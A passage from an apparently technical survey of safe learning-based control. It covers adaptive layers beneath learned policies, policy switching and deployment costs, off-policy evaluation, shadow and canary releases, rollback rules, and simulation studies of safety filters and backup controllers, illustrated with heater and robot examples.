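The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. If $\theta=0$ and the predictor follows the plant closely, the loop tolerates an extra delay of up to $\pi/(2\omega)$, which is 0.079 time units for $\omega=20$ and does not depend on $\Gamma$. This supports the defenders' claim that robustness need not depend on learning speed. But the formula for $u$ also implies that a fixed controller could behave in nearly the same way. In both cases the filter has to suit the plant. With $a=1$ and $\theta=5$, the loop is unstable unless $\omega$ exceeds 4, but a high $\omega$ leaves less tolerance for delay. The argument about bounds is harder to settle, because a controller with a worse bound does not necessarily behave worse.

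### An adaptive layer beneath a learned policy

Hovakimyan and other researchers have since used the method to support a neural network. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two layers, and the plant receives the sum of their outputs. The upper layer is a policy trained beforehand to imitate an expert. Its training method, Taylor series imitation learning, matches both the expert's actions and how those actions change with the state. The lower layer is an L1 controller with a predictor, an adaptation law and a low-pass filter, and it needs no training. It updates its estimate at fixed sampling times by a direct formula, so the numerical objection to high learning gains does not apply in the same form.

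The analysis splits the distance between the real plant's path and the expert's into two parts:

$$\text{total gap} \;\le\; \text{gap from imperfect imitation} \;+\; \text{gap from model error and noise}.$$

The bound on the first part depends on the upper layer's training and shrinks roughly as $(\log n)/n$ for $n$ expert demonstrations. The bound on the second part depends on the lower layer, and more demonstrations do not improve it. Engineers can therefore analyse the layers separately and add the two bounds.

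The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The modelled plant must be contracting under the expert's policy, and the designer must know how fast the model error and the noise can grow with the state. The combined bound holds only for comparisons with the expert's runs from the training set. The theorem also assumes that the effect of the actuators is known, so the model error may depend on time and state but not on the action. It therefore does not cover a plant twice as strong as its model, the case that made $Q=10$ unstable.

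Gahlawat and colleagues tested the design on a simulated plant with four state variables, using 20 expert trajectories for training. The learned policy worked on the modelled plant. When they added drift and noise that grew with the state, the policy became unstable without the lower layer, but with it the gap stayed bounded over 100 trajectories. The policy therefore needed a lower layer, but the experiment does not show that this layer had to be adaptive. It did not include a fixed PI controller, which is the obvious alternative given Ortega and Panteley's result.

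### The price of learning at any speed

With a constant-gain $Q$ and an exact model of a stable plant, the speed of learning does not affect stability, and the resonance that makes the MIT rule unstable cannot occur. The action is $-Q(t)\,d(t)$, so it stays bounded however quickly $Q$ changes, as long as $Q$ and the disturbance are bounded.

Barbara and colleagues prove their theorems for a network whose weights stay fixed during a run. If $Q$ has memory, switching rapidly between stable versions of it can be unstable. Suppose $Q$ stores two numbers. One version replaces the first number with twice the second and sets the second to zero, while the other replaces the second with twice the first and sets the first to zero. Either version alone erases the stored values within two steps, but if the learner alternates between them, the remaining value doubles at every step. A designer can prevent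 this by changing the weights only between runs, or by choosing versions that all satisfy one shared stability condition. Both options restrict how the learner can change $Q$.

The larger drawback is that these designs depend on parts that do not learn. A reversed actuator can make the base controller destabilising, and no choice of $Q$ is then guaranteed to help. Slow drift is less severe, but a learner at $Q=10$ on the three-lag plant has only a 10% margin if the plant weakens. Engineers can refit the model to follow the drift, but refitting adds a second learner, which the original proof does not cover.

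Barbara and colleagues identify the gain from the learner's output to the prediction error as critical for stability. This gain is zero if a linear model is exact, so adding a test signal to the learner's output would show how far the model has drifted. A monitor could then tighten the limit on $Q$ accordingly. Without a test signal, the drift could go unnoticed, like the thruster fault on a spacecraft that is already pointing correctly.

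## Analysis of learning on a copy and releasing policies rarely

The Youla and L1 designs limit what a learner can change on a live system. A release cycle lets the learner change any part of the policy, but only in a copy that does not control the plant. The copy learns from data that an older policy collected, and the plant does not benefit from the learning until the copy takes over.

### The release cycle

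For the heater, one turn of the cycle goes as follows:

1. Version 7 runs the heater with fixed parameters. At every step, the system records the measurements, the action, the reward and the probability with which version 7 chose that action.
2. On another computer, the learner copies version 7 and trains the copy on these records.
3. Engineers, or an automatic procedure, test the result as a candidate for version 8.
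4. If the candidate passes, it replaces version 7. Otherwise version 7 keeps running and the learner continues with more data.
5. Version 7 stays in storage so that the system can return to it, which engineers call a rollback.

As in iterative identification and control, the controller is fixed between releases, and data recorded under version 7 may not show how the plant will respond to version 8. A release can therefore install an unstable policy, and the gap-metric test cannot rule this out for a neural network.

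Even if every policy version is stable, the plant's deviation can grow when releases follow one another too quickly. Suppose the deviation at time $t$ after any release is at most $5e^{-t}$ times its size at the release. A release might then enlarge the deviation fivefold before it decays. If releases are at least $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ time units apart, the deviation cannot grow from one release to the next. A room that settles within hours easily meets this condition with weekly releases.

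### How many releases learning needs

Rare releases cost performance, because the plant keeps running version 7 after the learner has found something better. Theorists have calculated this cost for problems that come in episodes, meaning runs of $H$ steps from the same starting state. Regret then adds up the shortfall against the best policy, one term per episode. The switching cost counts the policy changes over $K$ episodes:

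$$N_{switch} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \mathbf 1\{\pi_k \neq \pi_{k+1}\},$$

where the indicator is 1 if the policy changes after episode $k$ and 0 if it does not.

In a tabular problem, which has a finite number $S$ of states and $A$ of actions, the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, where $T=KH$ is the total number of steps in $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022) achieved this growth with order $HSA\log\log T$ policy switches. They also proved that any algorithm with regret this low needs at least that many switches, up to a constant factor. Earlier algorithms with the same growth in regret needed switches in proportion to $\log T$. For $T=10^9$, $\log T$ is about 21 and $\log\log T$ is about 3.

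The algorithm starts with every possible policy and eliminates the poor ones in stages. After a stage of $n$ episodes, it knows each remaining policy's value to within about $1/\sqrt n$, leaving out factors that depend on $H$, $S$ and $A$. It discards any policy that is clearly worse than the best, so the survivors lose at most about $1/\sqrt n$ per episode. A following stage of $m$ episodes therefore costs about $m/\sqrt n$. With stages of length $K^{1/2}$, $K^{3/4}$, $K^{7/8}$ and so on, this comes to $\sqrt K$ every time:

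$$\frac{K^{3/4}}{\sqrt{K^{1/2}}} = \frac{K^{7/8}}{\sqrt{K^{3/4}}} = \sqrt K.$$

The actual stages are twice as long because each has two phases of exploration. A million episodes divide into four stages of about 2,000, 63,000, 356,000 and 579,000 episodes, and a billion episodes divide into only five. The algorithm can set this schedule before it starts.

The factor $HSA$ matters far more than $\log\log T$. A heater with 96 decisions a day, 20 temperature levels and 5 settings has $HSA=9{,}600$. Taking $\log\log T$ as 3 gives almost 29,000 releases, which would take 79 years at one a day. The constant factor could raise or lower this figure. The lower bound is for the hardest problem of a given size, in which the learner can't use experience at one temperature to predict what happens at the next. The temperature of a real room follows a heat equation with a few unknown constants, so a learner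 that uses the equation should need far fewer releases.

Accepting more regret can remove only the factor of 3 from the number of releases. Qiao and colleagues proved that any learner whose average regret goes to zero needs at least order $HSA$ switches. Their algorithm that explores first and then settles on one policy achieves this number, but its regret grows as $T^{2/3}$. For $T=10^9$, $T^{2/3}$ is a million and $\sqrt T$ is about 32,000, so removing the factor of 3 multiplies the regret by about 30 (again leaving out the other factors).

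Regret can be lower on easier problems. Velegkas, Yang and Karbasi (2022) proved in *The Best of Both Worlds* that if the best action in every state beats the second best by a fixed margin, regret need grow no faster than a power of $\log T$, with order $\log T$ switches.

A release rule can also depend on the data instead of a timetable. The algorithm of Qiao, Yin and Wang (2023), in *Logarithmic Switching Cost in Reinforcement Learning beyond Linear MDPs*, changes the policy only when a measure of the accumulated information has doubled. With one unknown parameter, the measure is

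$$1+\sum_k \varphi_k^2,$$

where $\varphi_k$ is the size of the signal that multiplies the parameter, scaled to be at most 1. After a million episodes the total cannot exceed 1,000,001, so it can double at most 19 times. With $d$ parameters at each of $H$ steps, the number of switches is of order $dH\log K$. Under this rule, a heater that runs near its target accumulates little information and triggers few releases, whereas a calendar would call for them regardless.

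### Deployments of equal size

A low switching cost limits the total number of releases but not the time between them, so two releases could be a minute apart. In practice, every release requires tests and labour, so engineers would rather run each version for a long, fixed period. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines deployment complexity as the number of deployments a learner needs to return a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Each deployment collects at most $N$ episodes, and $N$ must be fixed in advance.

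They analysed linear problems, in which the reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of $d$ known features, and the learner has to find the weights. If every deployed policy is deterministic, the learner needs order $dH$ deployments, because there are about $dH$ independent directions to explore and in the worst case a deterministic policy explores only a fixed number of them. A stochastic policy, which chooses at random among several ways of acting, can explore many directions in one deployment, so order $H$ deployments are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

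The dependence on $H$ remains because some states are reachable only by acting well beforehand. Huang and colleagues give the example of Breakout, a video game in which a new player never sees the screen with most of the bricks gone. Their lower bound for stochastic policies is of order

$$\frac{H}{\lceil\log_d(NH)\rceil}.$$

With $d=10$, $H=100$ and $N=100{,}000$, each deployment extends the learner's knowledge by about 7 steps, so learning takes about 14 deployments, compared with 1,000 for deterministic policies. Without a limit on $N$, one deployment would be enough, because an exponentially large batch of random actions would contain every useful sequence.

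An algorithm that deploys few policies can still need a lot of data. *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Qiao and Wang, 2022) gives an algorithm that needs $H$ deployments and, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $d$ is the feature dimension, $H$ is the number of steps per episode and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error in total reward. For $d=10$, $H=100$ and an error of 1 in a total reward of up to 100, that is $10^{12}$ episodes, more than any physical plant could supply.

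Qiao and Wang also proved that deployment efficiency is incompatible with the lowest regret. The conflict arises because every deployment runs the same number of episodes. With $K$ episodes and $M$ deployments, the first $K/M$ episodes run before the learner knows anything, so regret can be of order $K/M$. Keeping it near $\sqrt K$ takes about $\sqrt K$ deployments, or 1,000 for a million episodes. An engineer who mainly cares about the final policy can therefore release much less often than one who also needs good performance during learning.

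### When the plant drifts

All these bounds assume that the plant responds the same way in every episode. Several of the papers call their problems "non-stationary", but this only means that the response may differ between steps of an episode, such as morning and evening, while each day follows the same rules.

If the plant can change, eliminating policies is unsafe, because a policy that did poorly in the first stage may suit the plant later. In the timetable for a million episodes, the last stage also takes up 58% of the run, and its policies are based only on data collected before the stage began. The doubling rule has a similar weakness, because it gives a reading from the first winter the same weight as one from last week.

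A simple calculation shows how drift changes the number of releases. Suppose the running policy loses $v$ more each day as the plant drifts away from it, every release costs $c$, and a newly trained policy fits the plant perfectly. With $\tau$ days between releases, the average daily cost is

$$\frac{v\tau}{2}+\frac{c}{\tau},$$

which is lowest at $\tau=\sqrt{2c/v}$. For $v=0.01$ and $c=2$, the best interval is 20 days, or about 180 releases in ten years. The number of releases now grows in proportion to time instead of $\log\log T$. If the learner needs more than 20 days of data to catch up with the plant, no release schedule fully makes up for the drift.

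### Learning from an older policy's data

The learner wants to know how the copy would perform, but the records show what version 7 did. The standard correction weights each recorded episode by how much more likely the copy would have been to produce its actions. If $\mu$ is the policy that collected the data and $\pi$ the one in training, the weight is

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

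On average over many episodes, the weighted rewards equal what $\pi$ would have earned. But an episode's weight is the product of the ratios at each step, so it can become very large. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 50 steps, the weight is about 117, and that episode counts as much as 117 episodes with a weight of 1.

How often this happens depends on how much the policies differ. Suppose version 7 turns the heater up or down with equal probability and the copy turns it up with probability 0.55. The ratio is 1.1 for up and 0.9 for down, and a weight of 117 requires 50 ups in a row. The average squared weight is only $1.01^{50}\approx1.6$, so 1,000 recorded episodes are worth about 600 from the copy itself, a number called the effective sample size. If the copy turns the heater up with probability 0.8, the average squared weight rises to $1.36^{50}$, almost five million, and a million recorded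 episodes would be worth less than one.

Policy lag is the difference between the copy being trained and the released policy. The size of this difference matters more than the number of learner updates since the release, because a hundred tiny updates may change the copy less than a single large one. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) measures the size of the difference and the number of updates separately.

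Clipping is a common way to limit the weights. V-trace, a correction introduced with a distributed training system called IMPALA, calculates the target that the critic should predict for a state $s_k$ from the next $n$ steps:

$$V(s_k)+\sum_{t=k}^{k+n-1}\gamma^{\,t-k}\Bigl(\prod_{i=k}^{t-1}c_i\Bigr)\rho_t\,\bigl[r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the critic's error at one step, $r_t$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Both $c_i$ and $\rho_t$ are probability ratios, capped, often at 1. *GIPO* (2026) explains that $\rho_t$ bounds the correction at each step and $c_i$ bounds how errors propagate back to earlier steps. The method adds some bias but greatly reduces variance.

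The bias can be large because clipping reduces high ratios but leaves low ones unchanged. In an episode with 25 ratios of 1.1 and 25 of 0.9, the correct weight is 0.78. With a limit of 1, the product is $0.9^{25}\approx0.07$, so events 50 steps later have almost no influence on the target. *BRACE* (2026) identifies a related weakness when the only reward comes at the end of an episode, as when a laboratory tests a finished chemical batch. Unless the $n$ steps reach the end, the target contains only the critic's own predictions and no actual reward.

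Using fresher data avoids some of this. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, a 2026 study of language-model training, found that admitting data with a larger policy lag slowed early learning. The study separates the lag that builds up during an episode from the lag that builds up afterward, before the learner uses the finished record. A plant's operators can reduce the second kind by transferring records more often, even if they don't release policies more often.

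### One set of parameters, two policies

Even with no policy lag, the copy and the running policy may differ. Researchers have studied this mainly in large language models, whose developers use one program to generate text quickly and another to train the model. The actions are tokens (words or pieces of words). Yao and colleagues reported in 2025 that two such programs with identical parameters gave the same token different probabilities. Rounding is one cause, because computers do not always add numbers in the same order, and the order can change the rounded sum. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding 4 again gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,010.

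Most of the differences in token probability between the program that generates text and the one that trains on it are tiny, but a few are large. In *LongCat-Next*, a 2026 report on a language model, some tokens had a probability above 0.4 in the generating program and as low as 0.01 in the training program. The probabilities of the other tokens in the same text differed by about 0.001.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether this mismatch alone can ruin training. It compared a standard text generator with one whose probabilities matched the training program's exactly. The model was updated only once on each batch, which ruled out policy lag. With the standard generator, a model of about 30 billion parameters improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the matched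 generator, the reward reached 0.753. In a separate check on a smaller model, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update, while none did with matched programs. This is strong evidence for language models, but the effect may be much smaller for a heater policy, which has one output and needs far fewer calculations.

The mismatch and the policy lag need different corrections. Let $q$ be the probability with which the running policy chose an action, $p_{old}$ the probability that the training program computes from the same parameters, and $p$ the probability under the copy's current parameters. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, split the total difference exactly:

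$$\log p-\log q = \underbrace{(\log p-\log p_{old})}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{(\log p_{old}-\log q)}_{\text{numerical mismatch}}.$$

In the experiments, a small language model was trained on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps, and the program that generated its answers used either low-precision calculations or outdated parameters. The mismatch from low precision stayed roughly constant, but the mismatch from outdated parameters grew as training continued. One correction used clipped ratios. Another, score centering, subtracted the average update direction under the generating policy, which removes a bias that does not depend on which action turned out better.

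| Correction | Puzzles solved after training with low-precision generation | Puzzles solved after training with outdated parameters |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| clipped ratios | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The untrained model solved 8.2%, and training without mismatch or lag raised this to 46.5%. Score centering removed the effect of low precision but did poorly against lag, because the bias that lag leaves enters the next update and increases the lag further. A separate copy can therefore become unstable during training just as a learner in the loop can, but the result is a bad candidate, which the release tests may reject before it reaches a plant.

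Li and colleagues stop this growth by copying the current parameters to the generator whenever the effective sample size of the lag ratios falls below half. Copying takes little effort for a text generator, but on a plant each copy would be a policy release. The learner may need fresh data when no candidate has passed the tests. Engineers then have to stop training and wait, or collect more varied data with the version they already trust.

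The mismatch also affects what engineers should record and test. *FlashREINFORCE* stores the probability used to choose each action, because recalculating it later may give a different value. In *EPRO*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to predict how the execution program would behave with the copy's latest parameters, and find that the predictions get worse as the parameters move away from the last version that program ran. A release test should therefore run the candidate policy in the software that will control the plant, including any conversion to lower precision.

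### Estimating a policy before it runs

Off-policy evaluation estimates a candidate policy's value from the old policy's records. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) explains that a release requires a lower bound on that value that holds with a stated level of confidence, not just a high estimate. The resulting rule, safe policy improvement, is to release the candidate only if its lower bound is above the value of the policy now running.

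For example, a heating controller might make one decision each morning, whether to start the heater at five or six. The reward is 1 if the room is warm by seven at an acceptable cost, and 0 otherwise. Version 7 of the policy chooses five with probability 0.2. Over 1,000 mornings, it started the heater at five 200 times, with 180 successes, and at six 800 times, with 560 successes, for an average reward of 0.74.

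Version 8 would always start early. Each early morning gets a weight of $1/0.2=5$ and each late one a weight of 0, so the estimate is

$$\frac{5\times180}{1000}=0.90.$$

The weighted rewards are 5 on 180 mornings and 0 on the rest, with a variance of about 3.7. The standard error is therefore $\sqrt{3.7/1000}\approx0.061$, and the normal approximation gives a 95% lower bound of $0.90-1.645\times0.061\approx0.80$. That is above 0.74, so version 8 would pass.

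A stricter bound reverses the decision. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020), which deals with one-step decisions like this one, uses the empirical Bernstein inequality. For $n$ independent values between 0 and $b$ with sample variance $\hat\sigma^2$, the lower bound is

$$\text{estimate}-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

With $b=5$ and $\delta=0.05$, this gives $0.90-0.165-0.043\approx0.69$, so version 8 fails. Version 7's 0.74 is also an estimate, with an upper bound of 0.79 by the same method. With 3,000 mornings in the same proportions, version 8 could be released, because its lower bound would be 0.79 and version 7's upper bound would be 0.76. The strict test needs up to three times as much data, but it does not rely on a normal approximation, which can fail badly when a few large weights dominate.

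Such bounds soon become useless as episodes get longer, because they multiply a ratio for every step. *Bootstrapping with Models* instead fits a model of the plant to each of many resampled versions of the records and bases its bounds on the spread of the predictions. *CoinDICE* (2020) avoids the multiplication by estimating corrections for the whole distribution of states and actions. Both methods reduce the variance, but their results depend on how accurate the fitted functions are.

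Repeated testing weakens any of these bounds. If 20 candidates that are no better than version 7 each have a 5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Testing on the records used to train the candidate is worse, because training favours policies that look good on those records. Engineers can set aside part of the data for the final test and require a higher confidence level when they test many candidates.

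### States absent from the logs

Reweighting cannot provide data on actions that version 7 never took. Suppose version 8 would start the heater at four o'clock, which version 7 never did. Every weight is then 0, and so is the estimate. If the reward is −1 for a cold morning and 0 for a warm one, 0 is the best possible score, and the sample variance is also 0. A test that checks only the estimate and its variance would therefore approve version 8 with high confidence.

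Checking the average weight reveals this case, because the average should be close to 1. The check would miss a candidate that takes an untried action on one morning in 100, because this would lower the average by only 0.01, while in the earlier example chance alone would typically move it about 0.06 away from 1. That one morning may matter more than the other 99 if the untried action can burst a pipe.

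*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that evaluating a candidate policy requires less coverage than optimization, because the records only have to cover the states and actions the candidate would encounter. Even this can be hard on a plant with inertia. A slightly different action leads to a slightly different state, where the candidate again acts differently, and within a few steps it may be outside the recorded range. Many industrial controllers are also deterministic, so they always take the same action in a given state. Their records can't be reweighted to estimate how a policy that acts differently would perform unless engineers add some randomness in advance, which is exploration on the live system.

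A fitted model can only extrapolate to states missing from the data. It may be accurate under version 7 and wrong under version 8, as with the plants $P_1$ and $P_2$ that looked alike at a low gain. Engineers can instead keep the candidate close to version 7 where data are scarce, which makes the estimate more trustworthy but limits the possible improvement.

### Running beside the old policy

In shadow mode, the candidate policy receives live measurements and proposes actions while the old policy keeps control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this fourth of six steps. The first three are evaluation on held-out scenarios, stress tests in a simulator, and replay of records through a detailed model of the plant. The fifth is a limited release with safeguards, known as a canary release, and the sixth is full deployment once engineers have tested monitoring and rollback.

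Shadow mode can reveal a missing sensor, a slow calculation or a wildly different action without risk to the plant. It cannot show the consequences of the candidate's actions, because the states still come from the old policy. For example, in the heater loop $e_{k+1}=0.9e_k+2v_k$, version 7 uses a gain of 0.2, so a gap of 1 degree shrinks to 0.5 and then 0.25. In shadow mode, a version 8 with a gain of 1 would propose corrections of −1, −0.5 and −0.25, which shrink as they should. If it controlled the heater, it would multiply the gap by −1.1 at every step and make the loop unstable. Applying each proposal to a model for one step would reveal this if the model's value for the heater's strength were about right.

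*Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024) describes a learner that trains beside an existing controller and gradually takes over from it. The learner gains control only in states where a critic rates its action above the existing controller's. This avoids releasing the whole policy at once, but an overoptimistic critic could give the learner control in states where the critic's estimate is wrong.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared a full release process with immediate replacement on a simulated robot arm. The full process checked whether a new skill still worked with the existing software, obeyed the operating rules, behaved acceptably and left the recovery procedures intact. The skill then went through an isolated test, shadow mode, a controlled activation and monitoring. Over six rounds of upgrades with 15 random seeds, immediate replacement completed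 72.9% of tasks, but by the last round 60% of its activations were unsafe. The full process completed 67.4% and activated no unsafe version. Shadow mode found 40% of the regressions that the isolated test had missed. These results come only from simulation, and the researchers chose which kinds of faulty upgrade to include.

A canary release gives the candidate real control over a small part of the system, such as 5 heated offices out of 100 or a few robots in a fleet that receives updates during operation. If the 5 offices run for 20 days without a failure, and failures are independent across offices and days, the failure rate could still be as high as 3% per office per day at 95% confidence. For an operator with only one plant, the nearest equivalent is to limit the candidate to short periods or a narrow operating range, with a backup controller ready to take over.

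### Rollback

Automatic rollback needs a rule for deciding that a policy has become worse. Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019), in *Ctrl-Z*, trained simulated robots for 30 episodes at a time and then evaluated the current policy for 20 episodes. They compared every recent reward with every reward from an earlier version:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{pairs in which the current policy did better}}{20\times20}.$$

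If $\rho$ fell below 0.1 against any stored version (fewer than 40 wins in 400 pairs), the learner returned to the version that beat the current one by the widest margin. This rule improved a fairly unstable learning algorithm in five of six tasks and did not harm a more stable one.

The measure uses only the order of the rewards, which makes it robust to outliers but can be a drawback for a plant. A new policy that matches the old one in nine runs out of ten and wrecks the machine in the tenth would have an expected $\rho$ of about 0.45, far above the threshold. The rule also detects a bad policy only after running it for 20 episodes. This is harmless in a simulator, but a live system would need a separate monitor for single dangerous events.

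Monitoring average performance requires a prompt and relevant signal. *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (2020) warns that automatic rollback depends on a meaningful measure of quality, which deployments often lack. If a laboratory takes three days to analyse a product, the plant may make bad product for three days before the rollback. Qin and colleagues had direct access to the simulated robot's state, yet rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases in which behaviour worsened after activation.

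Rollback restores the old parameters but leaves the plant in whatever state the new policy created. Restoring version 7 can warm a cold room but cannot repair a burst pipe. Rollback also requires the plant to be in a state from which the old policy can control it, just as a backup controller requires the plant to be in its recoverable region.

An old policy may no longer suit the plant when the system rolls back to it. Suppose a technician fits a heater five times as strong, and version 8 learns a lower gain. A month later, a faulty sensor triggers a rollback to version 7, whose gain of 0.2 suited the old heater but makes the loop unstable with the new one. Stored versions therefore need retesting whenever the plant changes.

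## Simulation experiments with filters, handovers and backup controllers

In a simulator, researchers can run the same learner many times, with and without a protective layer, and let it crash when unprotected. Operators can rarely do this on a real plant. Most of the numbers on how filters and backup controllers affect learning come from such experiments.

### Learning to drive under a filter

Oh and colleagues used a simulated car with two driven wheels to test their theorem that a perfect filter does not lower the final policy's performance. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a wall.

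They trained the car with soft actor-critic (SAC) in three ways. One used the filter that simulates each action followed by the backup policy, another used the filter that relies on a learned safety estimate, and the third used no filter but ended the episode at any violation. For comparison, they also trained it with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected penalty for violations. Each method had five runs of 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

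The simulating filter prevented every violation. The filter using the learned estimate allowed some violations, but fewer than either method without a filter. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and plain SAC had the most on Circle. All three SAC versions reached about the same final return on Goal. On Circle, the policy trained with the simulating filter converged much sooner than the others and finished with a clearly higher return.

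Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to the layout of the tasks. Driving faster around the circle takes the car close to the wall, so a learner without the filter wastes many episodes on crashes. The shortest path to the goal often meets no obstacle, so the filter has little to prevent. This explanation is plausible, but two tasks are not enough to establish it.

The violation counts cover only the training of the driving policy. The backup policy and the safety estimate had already trained for two million steps, 13 to 20 times as long as the driving policy. For a live system, that earlier training would have to happen elsewhere. The comparison with CPO is also uneven, because CPO's network had 64 neurons per layer and the others had 256.

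### Learners that come to rely on the filter

The theorem assumes that the filter stays in place after training. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove it, partly because noisy sensors make a run-time filter hard to use on a walking robot. They tested removing the filter on a point robot that had to cross a square with randomly placed obstacles.

The robot moves at exactly the velocity $v$ that the policy proposes, unless the barrier filter corrects it. Let $h$ be the distance to the nearest obstacle and $a$ the unit vector pointing from that obstacle to the robot. If $a\cdot v$ is below $-\alpha h$, the robot is approaching too fast, and the filter replaces $v$ by

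$$v_{safe} = v - (a\cdot v + \alpha h)\,a,$$

which removes just enough of the motion towards the obstacle. A separate safety reward penalises the policy for proposals that need correction, and the penalty grows with the size of the correction. Yang and colleagues trained one policy with both, one with each alone and one with neither, then counted how often each reached the goal in 1,000 random layouts.

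| Training | Success with a run-time filter | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter did almost perfectly while the filter was running. Without the filter, it did worse than a policy trained with no protection.

This may be because a policy trained under the filter doesn't need to learn to steer around obstacles. Suppose the robot is touching an obstacle, so $h=0$, with $a=(-0.8,\,0.6)$, and the policy heads straight for the goal at $v=(1,0)$. The filter changes this velocity to $(0.36,\,0.48)$, so the robot slides along the obstacle at a speed of 0.6, gets past it and continues to the goal. A policy that always aims at the goal can therefore succeed under the filter. The unprotected policy lost reward each time it crashed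 during training, which taught it at least some avoidance.

The safety reward removes this shortcut. With the weights in the experiment, the proposal in the example would lose about 172 points, whereas a step straight towards the goal earns at most 20. The reward also seems to account for most of what the policy learned. With the safety reward alone, the policy succeeded in 91.9% of layouts, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 92.7% for the policy that also trained with a filter. The filter prevented violations during training and sped up convergence. It may also have made the policy more robust. When the researchers added noise to the robot's motion, the policy trained with the filter succeeded in 91.7% of layouts, against 87.6% for the one trained without it. They report no spread over repeated training runs, so this gap of four points could be luck.

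When Yang and colleagues removed the filter from a policy trained with both, the failure rate rose from 1.0% to 7.3%, or about one run in 14. This weakens their conclusion that such a policy can run safely without a filter. That failure rate may be tolerable for a robot that can get up after a fall, but probably not for a chemical plant.

Reliance on a filter is not a defect in itself. The filter would have to be missing from 79% of runs before the filter-only policy did worse overall than the unprotected one. The danger is that an engineer might count the trained policy as a second line of defence, when in this experiment it was worse than no defence at all. Testing the policy in the simulator with the filter switched off would reveal this before a release. The intervention rate during normal operation also hints at the problem, but it does not show what the policy would do alone.

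### Adding a filter to a finished policy

The opposite change, adding a filter to a policy trained without one, can also go badly. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, studied this with simulated four-legged robots playing a touchdown game on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Each robot tries to reach the opponent's line and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In an asymmetric version, one robot attacks and the other defends until time runs out.

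Their method, S2C, first trains a filter against a simulated adversary that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the playing policy with that filter and keeps the filter during matches. Four other methods trained without a filter. One ended the episode at a violation, one applied a fixed penalty, one used CPO, and one used a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty automatically. Wu and colleagues entered each of the four in the tournament twice, once as trained and once with the S2C filter added for matches. Every method had five training runs and played 31,200 games in each version. The arrows in the table point from the result as trained to the result with the added filter.

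| Training method | Symmetric game: wins (%) | Symmetric game: games without a violation (%) | Asymmetric game: wins (%) | Asymmetric game: games without a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| ending the episode | 56.0 → 51.3 | 84.2 → 87.6 | 68.1 → 46.0 | 69.7 → 69.1 |
| fixed penalty | 52.8 → 53.5 | 75.9 → 89.2 | 51.4 → 41.6 | 68.9 → 76.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 → 40.5 | 65.3 → 84.3 | 22.3 → 30.6 | 46.9 → 71.4 |
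| Lagrangian | 37.2 → 44.6 | 69.1 → 91.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 | 67.6 → 75.7 |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter raised safety by up to 22.4 percentage points and changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. Wu and colleagues use these figures to summarise the filter's effect, but the summary doesn't hold for the asymmetric game. There, the method that was strongest without a filter became no safer with one, and its win rate fell by 22 points. The researchers attribute this to the policies never having learned to work with the filter, so that they kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept interrupting them.

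Together with the point-robot results, this suggests that a policy learns to control the plant and filter as one system. Adding or removing a filter after training exposes the policy to dynamics it never trained on. A controller has a similar problem if it was designed for a model that was accurate only under the previous controller. An engineer who replaces or retunes a filter should therefore retest the policy, even if the new filter is better on every measure of filter performance.

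The theory behind S2C extends the result on filtered learning to games. If both filters are perfect, two policies in equilibrium in the filtered game are also in equilibrium among all safe policies, so neither player can gain by switching to another safe policy. The simulated filter was not perfect, as S2C still violated a limit in about one game in ten. In the symmetric tournament, the strongest opponent against S2C won 11 percentage points more games than it lost, while the strongest opponents against the other methods had margins of 54 to 75 points. Nobody trained an opponent specifically to beat S2C, so its weaknesses may be larger than these results show.

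### Blending instead of switching

A Simplex system switches control between the learner and the backup. Cao, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) that this abrupt switch harms learning. Once the backup has replaced an action, the outcome no longer depends on the action the policy proposed, so the learner finds out little about how to avoid the next switch. Lui Sha, one of the originators of Simplex, is a co-author.

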